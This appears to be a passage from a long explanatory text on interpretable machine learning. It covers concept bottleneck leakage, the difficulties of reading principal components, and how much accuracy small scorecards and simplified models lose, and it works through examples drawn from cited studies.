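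*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the ones people had given to individual photographs and found only about 82% agreement. The paper's best classifier trained on the individual labels identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. Only one person labelled each photograph, so the labels contain errors and 37.5% is not a strict upper limit on accuracy.

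They also checked which part of the bird each score depended on. In a model that computed each score from a small patch of the image, the concepts for body, wings and tail mostly relied on the head, which is a good clue to the species. They then tested a popular design that passes extra numbers to the second part along with each concept score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species 19.4% of the time. A person looking at the concept scores would have had little idea why the prediction changed.

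Newer designs may avoid some of these problems. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which researchers shuffle the concept labels and retrain the model. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. In the paper's tests, its own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design leaked strongly.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

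*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs another source of information. In one experiment, a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the concepts. Training had penalised the larger model for mistakes that remained after every concept was corrected, and its predictions still improved when people's labels replaced its concept scores. For a typical species, about four of the larger model's five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the limited model.

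This is a reasonable defence of the model's usefulness, but a person who knows all 22 concepts still can't work out its predictions from them. Correcting the concepts can also make its predictions worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that the conditions proposed for harmless leakage don't guarantee that a correction will help. Penalising mistakes that remain after all the concepts are corrected doesn't reliably prevent harm when a person corrects only a few, as most users would. Verghese and colleagues substantially reduced this harm by also penalising any correction that makes the prediction worse.

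Named concepts can help people make decisions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people on two tasks, using only six concepts for each to keep the mental effort low. In one task, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, though the gain from adding concepts was not significant. But when the model was wrong, people who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

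In the other task, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. From both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve on a prediction alone only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and try changing them to see what happens.

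## Why are principal components hard to interpret as features?

Principal component analysis, one of the most common ways to shrink a dataset, replaces many overlapping features with a few principal components, each a weighted sum of all the original features. A model with two components is usually harder for a person to follow than a model with ten original features, even though it has fewer inputs.

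### From features to components

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe how the method works. The data scientist first centres each feature by subtracting its average and, if the features have different units, usually standardises them, as with income in the previous section. A computer then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the features that varies most from case to case. The weights are called loadings, and their squares must add up to 1 because bigger weights would otherwise always produce more variance. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The data scientist keeps the first few components, often as many as it takes to cover 70% of the total variance.

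Suppose $x_1$ is an applicant's income and $x_2$ their savings, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.6. The variance of a weighted sum $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ is

$$a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2 \times 0.6 \times a_1a_2 = 1 + 1.2\,a_1a_2,$$

which is largest when both weights are $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The two components are therefore

$$z_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

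The sum, $z_1$, has a variance of 1.6 and the difference, $z_2$, a variance of 0.4. The total is 2, the same as for the two original features, so $z_1$ accounts for 80% of it. With more features, a computer finds the components by solving $Sa = \lambda a$, where $S$ is the table of correlations between the features, $a$ is the list of loadings and $\lambda$ is the component's variance.

### Two inputs and 22 multiplications

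Suppose training produces the model $2z_1 - z_2$. Replacing each component with its formula gives

$$2 \times \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.71x_1 + 2.12x_2.$$

The two versions always make the same prediction, but only the one on the right directly shows that savings count three times as much as income. Someone who sees the weights 2 and −1 has to combine them with the loadings to work this out.

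With ten features, calculating two principal components by hand takes 20 multiplications, and applying a linear model to them takes two more. The same model written in the original features takes 10. Training linear models on components is useful because uncorrelated inputs avoid the unstable weights that overlapping features, such as late and missed payments, can produce. But data scientists can rewrite the finished model in the original features before presenting it.

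This doesn't work for a decision tree. The condition "$z_1 > 1$" means that income plus savings exceeds 1.41. The boundary is a diagonal line on a graph of the two features, so a tree on the original features would need a staircase of conditions to approximate it, as with Slack and colleagues' rotated data. If the real boundary is diagonal, the tree on components may be much shorter. But with ten features, a person needs ten multiplications to calculate a component before comparing it with a threshold.

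### Signs, units and samples

A person could learn to read the sum and the difference of two features. With real data, components usually have more loadings to read, and the loadings can change for reasons unrelated to the people or things in the data.

The signs of a component's loadings are arbitrary. If a list of loadings solves the equation above, so does the list with every sign reversed, and different software may return either one. In Jolliffe and Cadima's plot of fossil teeth, large teeth happen to have low scores on the component that measures size. If the signs were reversed, a model trained on the component would make the same predictions, because its weight would change sign too, but a person who had learned that a high score means a small tooth would be wrong.

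The loadings also depend on the units. Jolliffe (2002), in the textbook *Principal Component Analysis*, analyses eight blood measurements from 72 patients. In the raw data, the platelet count varies far more than the other measurements because of its scale, so the first component is practically the platelet count alone and accounts for 98.6% of the variance. When the measurements are standardised, the first component has loadings between 0.17 and 0.49 in absolute value on all eight and accounts for 34.9%. The raw component is easier to read but of little use to a doctor, because it mainly reflects the scale of the platelet count.

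Components can also change from one sample to the next. Two standardised features with a nonzero correlation $r$ have their sum and difference as components, with variances of $1 + r$ and $1 - r$. If the correlation is 0.05 in one year's data and −0.05 in the next, the sum and the difference swap order, so "Component 1" means something else although the applicants have hardly changed. At a correlation of exactly zero, every direction has the same variance and the choice of components is arbitrary. The problem can be severe when there are far more features than cases. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genetic dataset with 59 cases and 21,225 features, and report that in some such settings the components of a sample hardly resemble those of the population it came from.

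### Small loadings that people cannot ignore

People often cope with a long list of loadings by looking only at the large ones. Jolliffe's textbook describes a warning against this by Cadima and Jolliffe (1995), using data on how much groups of French families spent on seven kinds of food. One component had loadings of 0.58 on bread, 0.41 on vegetables and 0.63 on milk. The other four were between −0.24 and 0.14. It is tempting to drop these four and read the component as overall spending on bread, vegetables and milk:

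$$0.58 \times \text{bread} + 0.41 \times \text{vegetables} + 0.63 \times \text{milk}.$$

This shortened version has a correlation of only 0.766 with the real component. The best approximation that uses the same three foods has a correlation of 0.964:

$$0.55 \times \text{bread} - 0.27 \times \text{vegetables} + 0.73 \times \text{milk}.$$

The weight on vegetables has changed sign, so the component now contrasts vegetables with bread and milk. This is probably because families who spend more on vegetables also spend more on some of the omitted foods, most of which had negative loadings. Without those foods, the weight on vegetables also reflects their effect, much as the weight on vaccination includes the effect of age in the flu example.

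A large loading doesn't guarantee that a feature matters, either. In another component of the same data, bread had the second-largest loading, 0.40. Yet the three foods that together best approximated this component, with a correlation of 0.975, did not include bread.

Rounding the loadings is much safer than dropping the small ones. When Jolliffe rounds the loadings of the first standardised blood component to the nearest 0.2, they all become 0.2 or 0.4 in size, and the component's direction changes by only about 8 degrees. A person could then calculate the component, up to a constant factor, by adding and subtracting the measurements and counting some of them twice, but they would still have to use all eight.

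### Variance is not relevance

Principal component analysis does not use the outcome the model is supposed to predict. If a loan's risk depended on the difference between income and savings, a data scientist who kept only their sum would retain 80% of the variance but lose all the information useful for predicting risk.

*A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives a real example from airports, which need to predict the height of the lowest clouds. This height depends on humidity, and a good measure of humidity is the gap between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water. Temperature and dewpoint tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was approximately this difference.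 It accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

Jolliffe also found three published cases where low-variance components mattered. One study used ten weather variables to predict when the monsoon would begin, and its most useful components were the eighth, second and tenth. A chemical engineering study needed a component with 0.06% of the variance, and an economics study needed one with 0.04%. Jolliffe was looking for such cases, so we can't tell from four examples how common the problem is. In two older textbook examples, the components with the most variance were the ones that mattered, although other statisticians later disputed one of those examples.

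The Cardiff component was also unusually easy to interpret, because meteorologists already use the gap between temperature and dewpoint. Someone who kept only the highest-variance components would have discarded a meaningful and predictive feature.

### A mixture of age, height and income

Even if a component is stable and predictive, a person may have no idea what it measures. Michael Mahoney and Petros Drineas, who develop alternatives to principal components, illustrate this with a component from a dataset about people, which *CUR Matrix Approximation through Convex* (2025) repeats:

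$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{age} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\text{height} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{income}$$

Mahoney and Drineas describe a principal component of age, height and income as "not particularly informative or meaningful". People score highly on it if they are old, short and rich. It is hard to interpret because nobody has a concept that matches this mixture, and there is no reason in the data to think it corresponds to a single thing in the world. The length of the formula isn't the problem, since it has only three loadings and all three features are readable.

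The credit score in the first section also combines years, percentages and late payments. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that adding features with different units is mathematically valid, and that ordinary linear models do it all the time. But a lender can say what the credit score is for, and each weight is the amount a feature changes the score. The mixture of age, height and income doesn't estimate anything, and its weights show only which combination varied most among the people in the dataset. If another model uses the mixture as an input, a reader has to understand that model's weight on a quantity that has no meaning of its own.

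### Four remedies and their costs

Statisticians have several ways to make components easier to read:

| Remedy | What a person gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax rotation | Components whose loadings are mostly either large or close to zero | The ranking by variance, and either uncorrelated components or perpendicular loadings |
| Sparse components | Components with many loadings of exactly zero | Some of the variance, and one of the same two properties |
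| Non-negative factorisation | Parts that add up and never cancel out | Contrasts between features, and any data with negative values |
| Selecting columns | A few of the original features | Whatever the other features would have added |

Varimax rotation turns the chosen components within the space they span, so together they account for the same variance as before. In the example with income and savings, it undoes the analysis. The loadings of 0.71 are neither large nor close to zero, and the rotation that best separates them into large and near-zero values gives back $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a variance of 1 and still correlated at 0.6. In larger datasets, the rotated loadings are usually small instead of exactly zero, so people are still tempted to ignore them. Jolliffe and Cadima add that keeping one more component can change all the rotated ones considerably.

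Sparse methods do produce exact zeros. One of them, which Jolliffe helped to develop, limits the sum of the absolute loadings:

$$|a_1| + |a_2| + \dots + |a_p| \le t$$

With $p$ features, a limit $t$ of $\sqrt{p}$ or more has no effect. As the limit falls, more loadings become zero, until at $t = 1$ each component is a single feature. Jolliffe's textbook applies this method to 13 measurements of pit props, the timbers that support the roof of a mine. The ordinary first component uses all 13 measurements and accounts for 32.5% of the variance, while the sparse version uses seven and accounts for 29.1%.

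Another method restricts the loadings to whole numbers. Its first component for the pit props accounts for 28.2% of the variance and has only 1, 0 and −1 as loadings, so a person can calculate it by adding and subtracting. But by the fourth component, the loadings range from 20 to 603 in size.

Jolliffe and Cadima give a larger example, with air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere. The ordinary first component mixes pressure patterns over the Atlantic and the Pacific. The sparse version mainly reflects the difference in pressure between the northern and southern parts of the North Atlantic, a pattern meteorologists call the North Atlantic Oscillation. It explains 17% of the variance, compared with 21% for the ordinary component. For most readers, a pattern that already has a name seems worth the loss of four percentage points.

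Non-negative factorisation approximates a table of data, $X$, as the product of two smaller tables, $W$ and $H$, that contain no negative numbers. For the French families, it might describe each family's spending as so much of one typical basket of food plus so much of another. A person may find it easier to think about baskets that add up than about components that partly cancel out. But this method could not produce a component that contrasts vegetables with bread and milk, and each basket may still contain a little of everything.

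*Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions* (Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan, 2008) proposes using actual columns and rows of the data instead of mixtures of them. One way to choose columns is by their leverage, the average of a feature's squared loadings across the components. *Multivariate analysis reveals differentially expressed genes among distinct subtypes of diffuse astrocytic gliomas*, a study of brain tumours, applies this method to 44,723 measurements of gene activity. *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry* describes a use in chemical imaging, where the selected rows and columns are measured spectra and images that a chemist can inspect directly. These spectra and images also contain no negative values, because the instrument counts particles.

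Selecting columns makes the summary less accurate. If a data scientist keeps only income and estimates savings from it, income accounts for all of its own variance and 36% of the variance of savings. That is 1.36 out of a total variance of 2, or 68%, compared with 80% for the sum of income and savings. The loss may matter little when features overlap heavily. *rCUR*, which describes software for this method, notes that gene studies often contain far more information than researchers need to sort samples into a few categories. A selected feature can still mislead people if it predicts well only because it is correlated with dropped features. Selecting columns by how much of the variance they explain can also miss a feature as important as the humidity in the Cardiff data.

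Another option is to build new features from just a few old ones. In *On Explaining Machine Learning Models by Evolving Crucial and Compact Features*, Virgolin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2019) used a search procedure to find short formulas that helped a model predict. On a dataset about yachts, the search replaced six features with two formulas that used only a measure of hull shape and a measure of speed. The share of the variation in the outcome that the model explained (its coefficient of determination) rose from 85% to 98%. Nobody would calculate this model by hand, but with two inputs its predictions fit on a single graph. Across 21 datasets, two short formulas were often enough to match the full set of features. Mixing features therefore doesn't have to make them unreadable. It helps that these formulas are short and chosen for how well they predict the outcome.

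### Kernel components

An ordinary principal component is a weighted sum of the original features, so a person can see how each feature contributes. In kernel principal component analysis, a version for curved patterns, a component is a weighted sum of a case's similarities to every case in the training data, so the weights don't show how each feature contributes. With 1,000 training cases, a person would have to calculate 1,000 similarities, each of which may involve every feature, to find the value of one component for a single case.

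Ordinary components can be converted back into features exactly, as with the model $2z_1 - z_2$. Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023) explain in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA* that kernel components usually can't be, so they rank the original features by how far a small change in each would move the cases along the components. A biologist can use the ranking to see which genes matter, but not how a component combines them.

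Zhang and Xiong (2025), in *Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data*, approximate each kernel component with a limited number of terms, such as a feature or a product of features. This shows how features combine, but people find interactions, such as products, harder to follow than sums. Zhang and Xiong also care more about which terms the method selects than about the exact weights, so their result is better for understanding the data than for calculating a component.

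### Components that people can read

Some principal components do match a concept people already have. Jolliffe and Cadima's review gives an example using nine measurements of length, width and height on each of 88 fossil teeth from a mammal that lived about 200 million years ago. All the loadings on the first component have the same sign, so it represents overall size, and it accounts for 78.8% of the variance. The second contrasts the three length measurements with the other six, so it represents shape, and it accounts for another 16.7%.

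We can check this interpretation against the original data. A tooth at the "large" end of the first component is the largest on six of the nine measurements and close to the largest on the other three. The components also helped researchers separate two groups of teeth. The compact group is thought to come from the expected species, and the more varied group seems to belong to a related animal.

These teeth are a favourable case, because all nine features are in the same units and measure similar things. The result is also partly to be expected, because when every feature is positively correlated with every other, the first component's loadings all have the same sign and each later component must have both positive and negative loadings. "Size" and "shape" are therefore natural labels for many sets of body measurements, whatever the animal. Jolliffe warns in his textbook that people can be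 too ready to find such labels, since with some ingenuity they can interpret even a component that arose by chance.

The best-known readable components come from genetics. *Genes mirror geography within Europe* (Novembre, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) analysed 197,146 positions in the DNA of 1,387 Europeans. A plot of these people on the first two components resembled a map of Europe, with recognisable Iberian and Italian peninsulas. The first component explained 71% of the variation in latitude, and the second explained 72% of the variation in longitude. Among populations with more than six people in the sample, predictions from DNA alone placed half of the individuals within 310 km of their reported origin. *The Genetic Map of Europe* (Khan, 2008) describes another study, of 2,500 Europeans, in which people from the same region also clustered together.

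Nobody could have read this from the loadings, because each component has 197,146 of them. The researchers recognised the components by comparing people's scores with a map. A geneticist can give the first component a rough name, "north to south", but could not calculate it by hand or say exactly what it contains. The name also doesn't account for all of the variation in the scores. Together, the two components account for only 0.45% of the genetic variance, another case where a small share of the variance carries a lot of useful information.

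Geneticists disagree about how much to trust such pictures. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, tested twelve common uses of the method on human data and on a simple model made of colours, and concluded that the results can be artefacts of the data and that researchers can easily manipulate them to get the outcome they want. This is a serious objection to studies that infer a group's origins or history from its position on a plot.

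This objection applies less to the map of Europe than to most such plots, because Novembre and colleagues could compare the map with where people or their grandparents came from, which the analysis had not used. They had narrowed the sample considerably, leaving out people whose grandparents came from different places, but they report that the main result holds when nearly all of these restrictions are removed. The direction of the axes is less reliable. The first component runs roughly from north-northwest to south-southeast, which might reflect how people settled the continent, but Novembre and colleagues warn that its direction also depends on where the samples came from.

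## How much accuracy is lost by keeping a model small and readable?

A small model can lose accuracy by leaving out useful features, rounding its weights, or ignoring interactions between features. On tables of named features, such as loan or medical records, the first two often reduce accuracy only slightly if training accounts for these limits from the start. Ignoring interactions can lose no accuracy or almost all of it, depending on the data.

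### Building the limit into training

A training procedure normally looks for the weights with the lowest prediction loss, a measure of how badly the predictions fit past cases. To get a small model, a data scientist can add a charge for every feature the model uses. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \times (\text{number of non-zero weights}).$$

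Here $s_i$ is the model's score for case $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the average loss over $n$ cases. If a model gives a patient a 73% risk of cancer, the loss is 0.31 if they have cancer and 1.31 if they don't. $C_0$ is the penalty for each feature. With a penalty of 0.01, a sixth feature isn't worth including if it only lowers the average loss from 0.470 to 0.465. The data scientist can also set a maximum number of features, such as five.

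Finding the best small model is hard because there are so many candidates. With 57 features to choose from, there are about 4.2 million sets of five. If each weight must be a whole number between −5 and 5, each set allows 100,000 combinations of non-zero weights, or about 420 billion models in total. Ustun and Rudin's program rules out large groups of these without checking each one. They ran it for up to 20 minutes on each of six datasets, with a limit of five features. On two datasets, it proved that no model within the limits was better than the one it had found. On a dataset of spam emails, it could not rule out a model that scored 28% lower on the quantity it minimizes.

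The lasso is an easier substitute that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes instead of the number of non-zero weights, as in the sparse components of the previous section. A computer can then reach the best solution by gradual improvement, and many weights still become exactly zero. However, the lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps. Suppose the best weights for three uncorrelated features are 3, 1 and 0.4. A lasso penalty strong enough to remove the third might give 2.5, 0.5 and 0, while a fixed penalty for each non-zero weight can give 3, 1 and 0.

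### A five-item scorecard

A scorecard is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, called points. Ustun and Rudin's method produced this one from 961 mammogram cases:

| Item | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| The mass has an irregular shape | +1 |
| The patient is 60 or older | +1 |
| The mass has an oval shape | −1 |
| The mass has an obscured margin | −1 |
| The mass has a circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −2 |

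The total gives the risk of breast cancer:

| Total | Risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| −1 | 26.9% |
| −2 | 11.9% |
| −3 | 4.7% |

A 67-year-old with an irregular mass and an obscured margin scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so her risk is 73.1%. If the margin were circumscribed instead, she would score 0 and her risk would be 50%. The second table comes from the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{total}}},$$

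but nobody has to calculate it, because there are only six possible totals.

The 50% risk for someone who meets none of the conditions reflects the high rate of cancer in the dataset, which was 46% of cases. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes the patients as people who were having a biopsy, so the card would greatly overstate the risk for women at a routine screening.

Ustun and Rudin use AUC to measure how well a model ranks cases. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This card's AUC on new cases is 0.843.

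### Many models that are almost equally good

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that when data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features, complex models often do no better than simple ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a tool with over 130 inputs that predicts reoffending no more accurately than three rules about age and past crimes.

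In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a credit dataset that FICO released for a competition to explain black boxes. A single decision tree was right about 72% of the time, similar to the best neural networks and combinations of trees, although the organisers had thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on this dataset.

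Rudin's explanation starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many different models fit the same data about equally well. Liu and colleagues give a small example with two five-item scorecards for the mammogram data. One uses oval shape, and the other replaces it with whether the patient is 45 or older. Their AUCs on the same test cases are 0.853 and 0.859.

If there are many good models, some of them may be simple. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace this abundance to noise, meaning outcomes that the features don't fully determine. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so data scientists restrict themselves to simpler ones. A larger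 share of these simpler models perform about equally well. If an even simpler kind of model can closely imitate this large group of good models, some models of that kind should be nearly as accurate.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves only under certain conditions that a simpler, nearly as accurate model exists, and finding one can still be hard. Rudin and colleagues suggest running many different algorithms first. Similar results from all of them would be a hopeful sign that the search is worthwhile.

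Rudin also uses "simple" broadly. She includes generalised additive models and carefully optimised trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, but considers plain linear models too simple for many problems. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which a single weight on age can't represent. Evidence that additive models match the accuracy of black boxes therefore doesn't show that five-item scorecards do.

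The choice among equally accurate models can also matter a great deal to one person, even when a doctor could easily explain each model's prediction. For a 50-year-old woman with an oval mass and an obscured margin, the estimated risk is 11.9% on Ustun and Rudin's card, and 22.8% and 34.6% on the two cards from Liu and colleagues.

### Images, text and other data with little noise

Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. She attributes this to the low noise in these problems. Whether a photograph shows a chair is not a matter of chance, so making a model more complex can keep bringing it closer to perfect accuracy. Individual pixels and words also carry little meaning alone, so a short list of them leaves out most of the relevant information.

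Rudin and colleagues mention neural networks that compare each new image with past cases and are as accurate as ordinary image networks. These networks are easier to interpret, but they are too large for anyone to work through by hand.

Some tabular datasets also have little noise, so a nearly perfect answer is possible and a small loss of accuracy may be unacceptable. Ustun and Rudin's five-item scorecard for poisonous mushrooms has an AUC of 0.989, which would be excellent for predicting loan defaults. But it still predicts a 1.8% risk that a mushroom with no smell and broad gills, the safest combination on the card, is poisonous.

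### The cost of fewer features

The best evidence on this cost compares models of different sizes on the same problem. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on predicting seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 brain recordings and 87 variables:

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with no size limit | 29 | 0.844 |
| Optimised scorecard | 6 | 0.819 |
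| Optimised scorecard | 5 | 0.816 |
| Optimised scorecard | 4 | 0.801 |
| Logistic regression limited to four features by standard penalties | 4 | 0.742 |

Going from 29 features to four lowered performance by 0.043 with the optimised scorecard and by 0.102 with standard methods, even though the scorecard also had to use whole numbers and meet the doctors' other requirements. Most of the loss with standard methods therefore came from poor training, but someone who had tried only those methods would have blamed the size limit. The differences between the three scorecards are small compared with the variation between test samples. The doctors preferred four features to five because the fifth would have taken them longer to check.

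### The cost of rounded and equal weights

Rounding weights after training can accidentally remove features. In an example from Liu and colleagues, lasso weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The fourth feature disappears, and the first no longer counts more than the next two. They try multiplying the weights before rounding. Doubling them first would give 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the table that converts totals to risks can undo the doubling.

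The most extreme rounding gives every feature the same weight and keeps only its sign. The psychologist Robyn Dawes is known for the finding that such equal weights often predict nearly as well as fitted ones. One reason is that two weighted sums of the same features tend to rank people similarly. For $k$ standardised, uncorrelated features with weights $w_j$, the correlation between the fitted score and the equally weighted one is

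$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|}{\sqrt{k \sum_j w_j^2}}.$$

The credit score has standardised weights of 20, −20 and −60. Replacing them with 1, −1 and −1 gives a score that correlates 0.87 with the original. The correlation rises to 0.96 if people who do well on one feature tend to do well on the others, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Equal weights also avoid the estimation errors in fitted weights, which are especially large when there are few past cases.

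Equal weights work badly when one feature matters far more than the rest. If the weight on late payments were −200, the correlation without overlap would fall to 0.69. Equal weights also need the right signs, and a feature's sign can depend on the other features in the model, as with vaccination in the flu example.

Ustun and Rudin tested equal weights on six datasets, using at most five features. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and how often the event happened.

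| What the model predicts | AUC, optimised | AUC, equal weights | Calibration error, optimised | Calibration error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.854 | 0.814 | 2.6% | 25.4% |
| Breast cancer | 0.843 | 0.842 | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.989 | 0.969 | 1.8% | 19.9% |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.699 | 0.698 | 2.4% | 21.8% |
| Spam | 0.928 | 0.861 | 11.7% | 33.4% |
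| Response to a marketing call | 0.760 | 0.715 | 1.3% | 6.2% |

Equal weights ranked people practically as well on two of the six datasets and noticeably worse on the other four. Risk estimates from equal weights were worse on all six, usually by a lot. This loss of accuracy matters more to a doctor who chooses a treatment based on the risk than to a lender who only wants to rank applicants.

Equal weights can still give good risk estimates. The optimised scorecard for rearrest uses them, with four items worth +1 and one worth −1. It predicts risk well because the training procedure selected the features, points and starting value together to make the risk estimates accurate.

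### The cost of ignoring interactions

Suppose half of a lender's borrowers are paid weekly and half monthly, and half of each group repay weekly and half monthly. Borrowers whose pay and repayments follow the same schedule default 5% of the time, and the others 25%. The average risk is 15% for either pay schedule and for either repayment schedule. A linear model therefore predicts 15% for everyone, however precise its weights, and so does a generalised additive model. A tree with three conditions predicts the correct risk for all four groups.

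This is an extreme case, and *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens on real data. This is the benchmark mentioned in the first section, which kept its trees shallow. It compares sixteen methods on 216 datasets, 137 for predicting a number (regression) and 79 for predicting a yes or no (classification):

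| Model type | What a person reads | Predicting a number | Predicting yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | A curve for each feature and up to two interactions | Best average rank | Slightly ahead |
| Symbolic regression | A short formula | Second group | Not tested |
| Additive neural network | A curve for each feature | Second group | No clear position |
| Polynomial regression with lasso | A sum that includes powers and products of features | Second group | Not tested |
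| Linear models, including lasso | A weighted sum | Third group | No clear position |
| Decision trees | Up to six conditions per case | Third group | No clear position |
| Nearest neighbours | Similar past cases | Third group | No clear position |
| Naive Bayes | A separate probability for each feature | Not tested | Worst |

*InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model whose training procedure improves the curve for one feature at a time, in rotation. The model did best in the benchmark with no more than two interactions, which suggests that curves often matter more than interactions in ordinary tabular data. Nearly all the regression methods performed about equally when a straight line fitted the data well, but linear models fell behind as the relationships became more curved.

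The lasso used fewer features than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked lower on average than the explainable boosting machine, but their scores did not differ significantly. It did relatively worse on large datasets. Tripling its training time didn't help, and Billa and colleagues think its strong preference for short formulas kept it from using finer patterns in the data.

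For yes-or-no predictions, optimised decision trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times longer to train. More computing time can therefore make a model readable with little loss of accuracy.

The benchmark compares interpretable models only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy they lose relative to a black box. *InterpretML* reports that the explainable boosting machine performs about as well as random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees.

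### Simplifying one equation step by step

In August 2026, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured several of these costs on the same models. They started from an equation that multiplies all the features together, each raised to a fitted power. For one loan dataset, it had 42 features. They then simplified it in four ways:

- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest powers.
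- The directional rule replaces the remaining powers with +1 or −1.
- The scorecard asks whether each remaining feature is above or below its median, and gives one to five points for a risky answer.
- The tally gives every risky answer one point.

The table shows average precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real defaults or frauds, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Guessing would score the same as the share of defaults or frauds in the data. The numbers in brackets show fidelity, which is how closely each version's ranking of cases matches the full equation's, with 1 meaning identical rankings.

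| Dataset | Guessing | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
| Credit card default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
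| Credit card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

Pruning barely reduced accuracy, partly because Lumadjeng and colleagues kept as many features as they needed to stay within 0.01 of the full equation on separate data. The number of features they needed is more informative than the small loss. They kept about six of 42 for loan default and three of 30 for credit card fraud.

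Discarding the sizes of the powers barely changed accuracy on two datasets but reduced it substantially on loan default, where one fitted power was 16 times another. On credit card default, the directional rule was as accurate as the full equation but ranked many borrowers differently, so a lender could use the rule in place of the equation but not to explain the equation's decisions.

The scorecards did badly mainly because Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed every cut-off at the median, to isolate the effect of turning measurements into yes-or-no answers. Half of all transactions are above the median, so one such condition can at most double the share of fraud among the transactions it flags. Three independent conditions could raise that share from 0.17% to about 1.4%, which is too low to be useful for finding rare frauds. A procedure that chooses its own cut-offs, like those used to make the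 mammogram cards, could do much better. The features in the fraud dataset are also anonymous principal components, so a readable format would not have made them meaningful.

Rounding can also mislead readers about how much each feature matters. In one account-fraud equation, the number of accounts sharing an internet address had a power of 0.56 and the customer's sex had a power of 0.01. The scorecard gives the shared address 5 points and sex 1 point, the minimum for any feature it keeps. A reader would think sex mattered a fifth as much as the shared address, when its power was only 1/56 as large.

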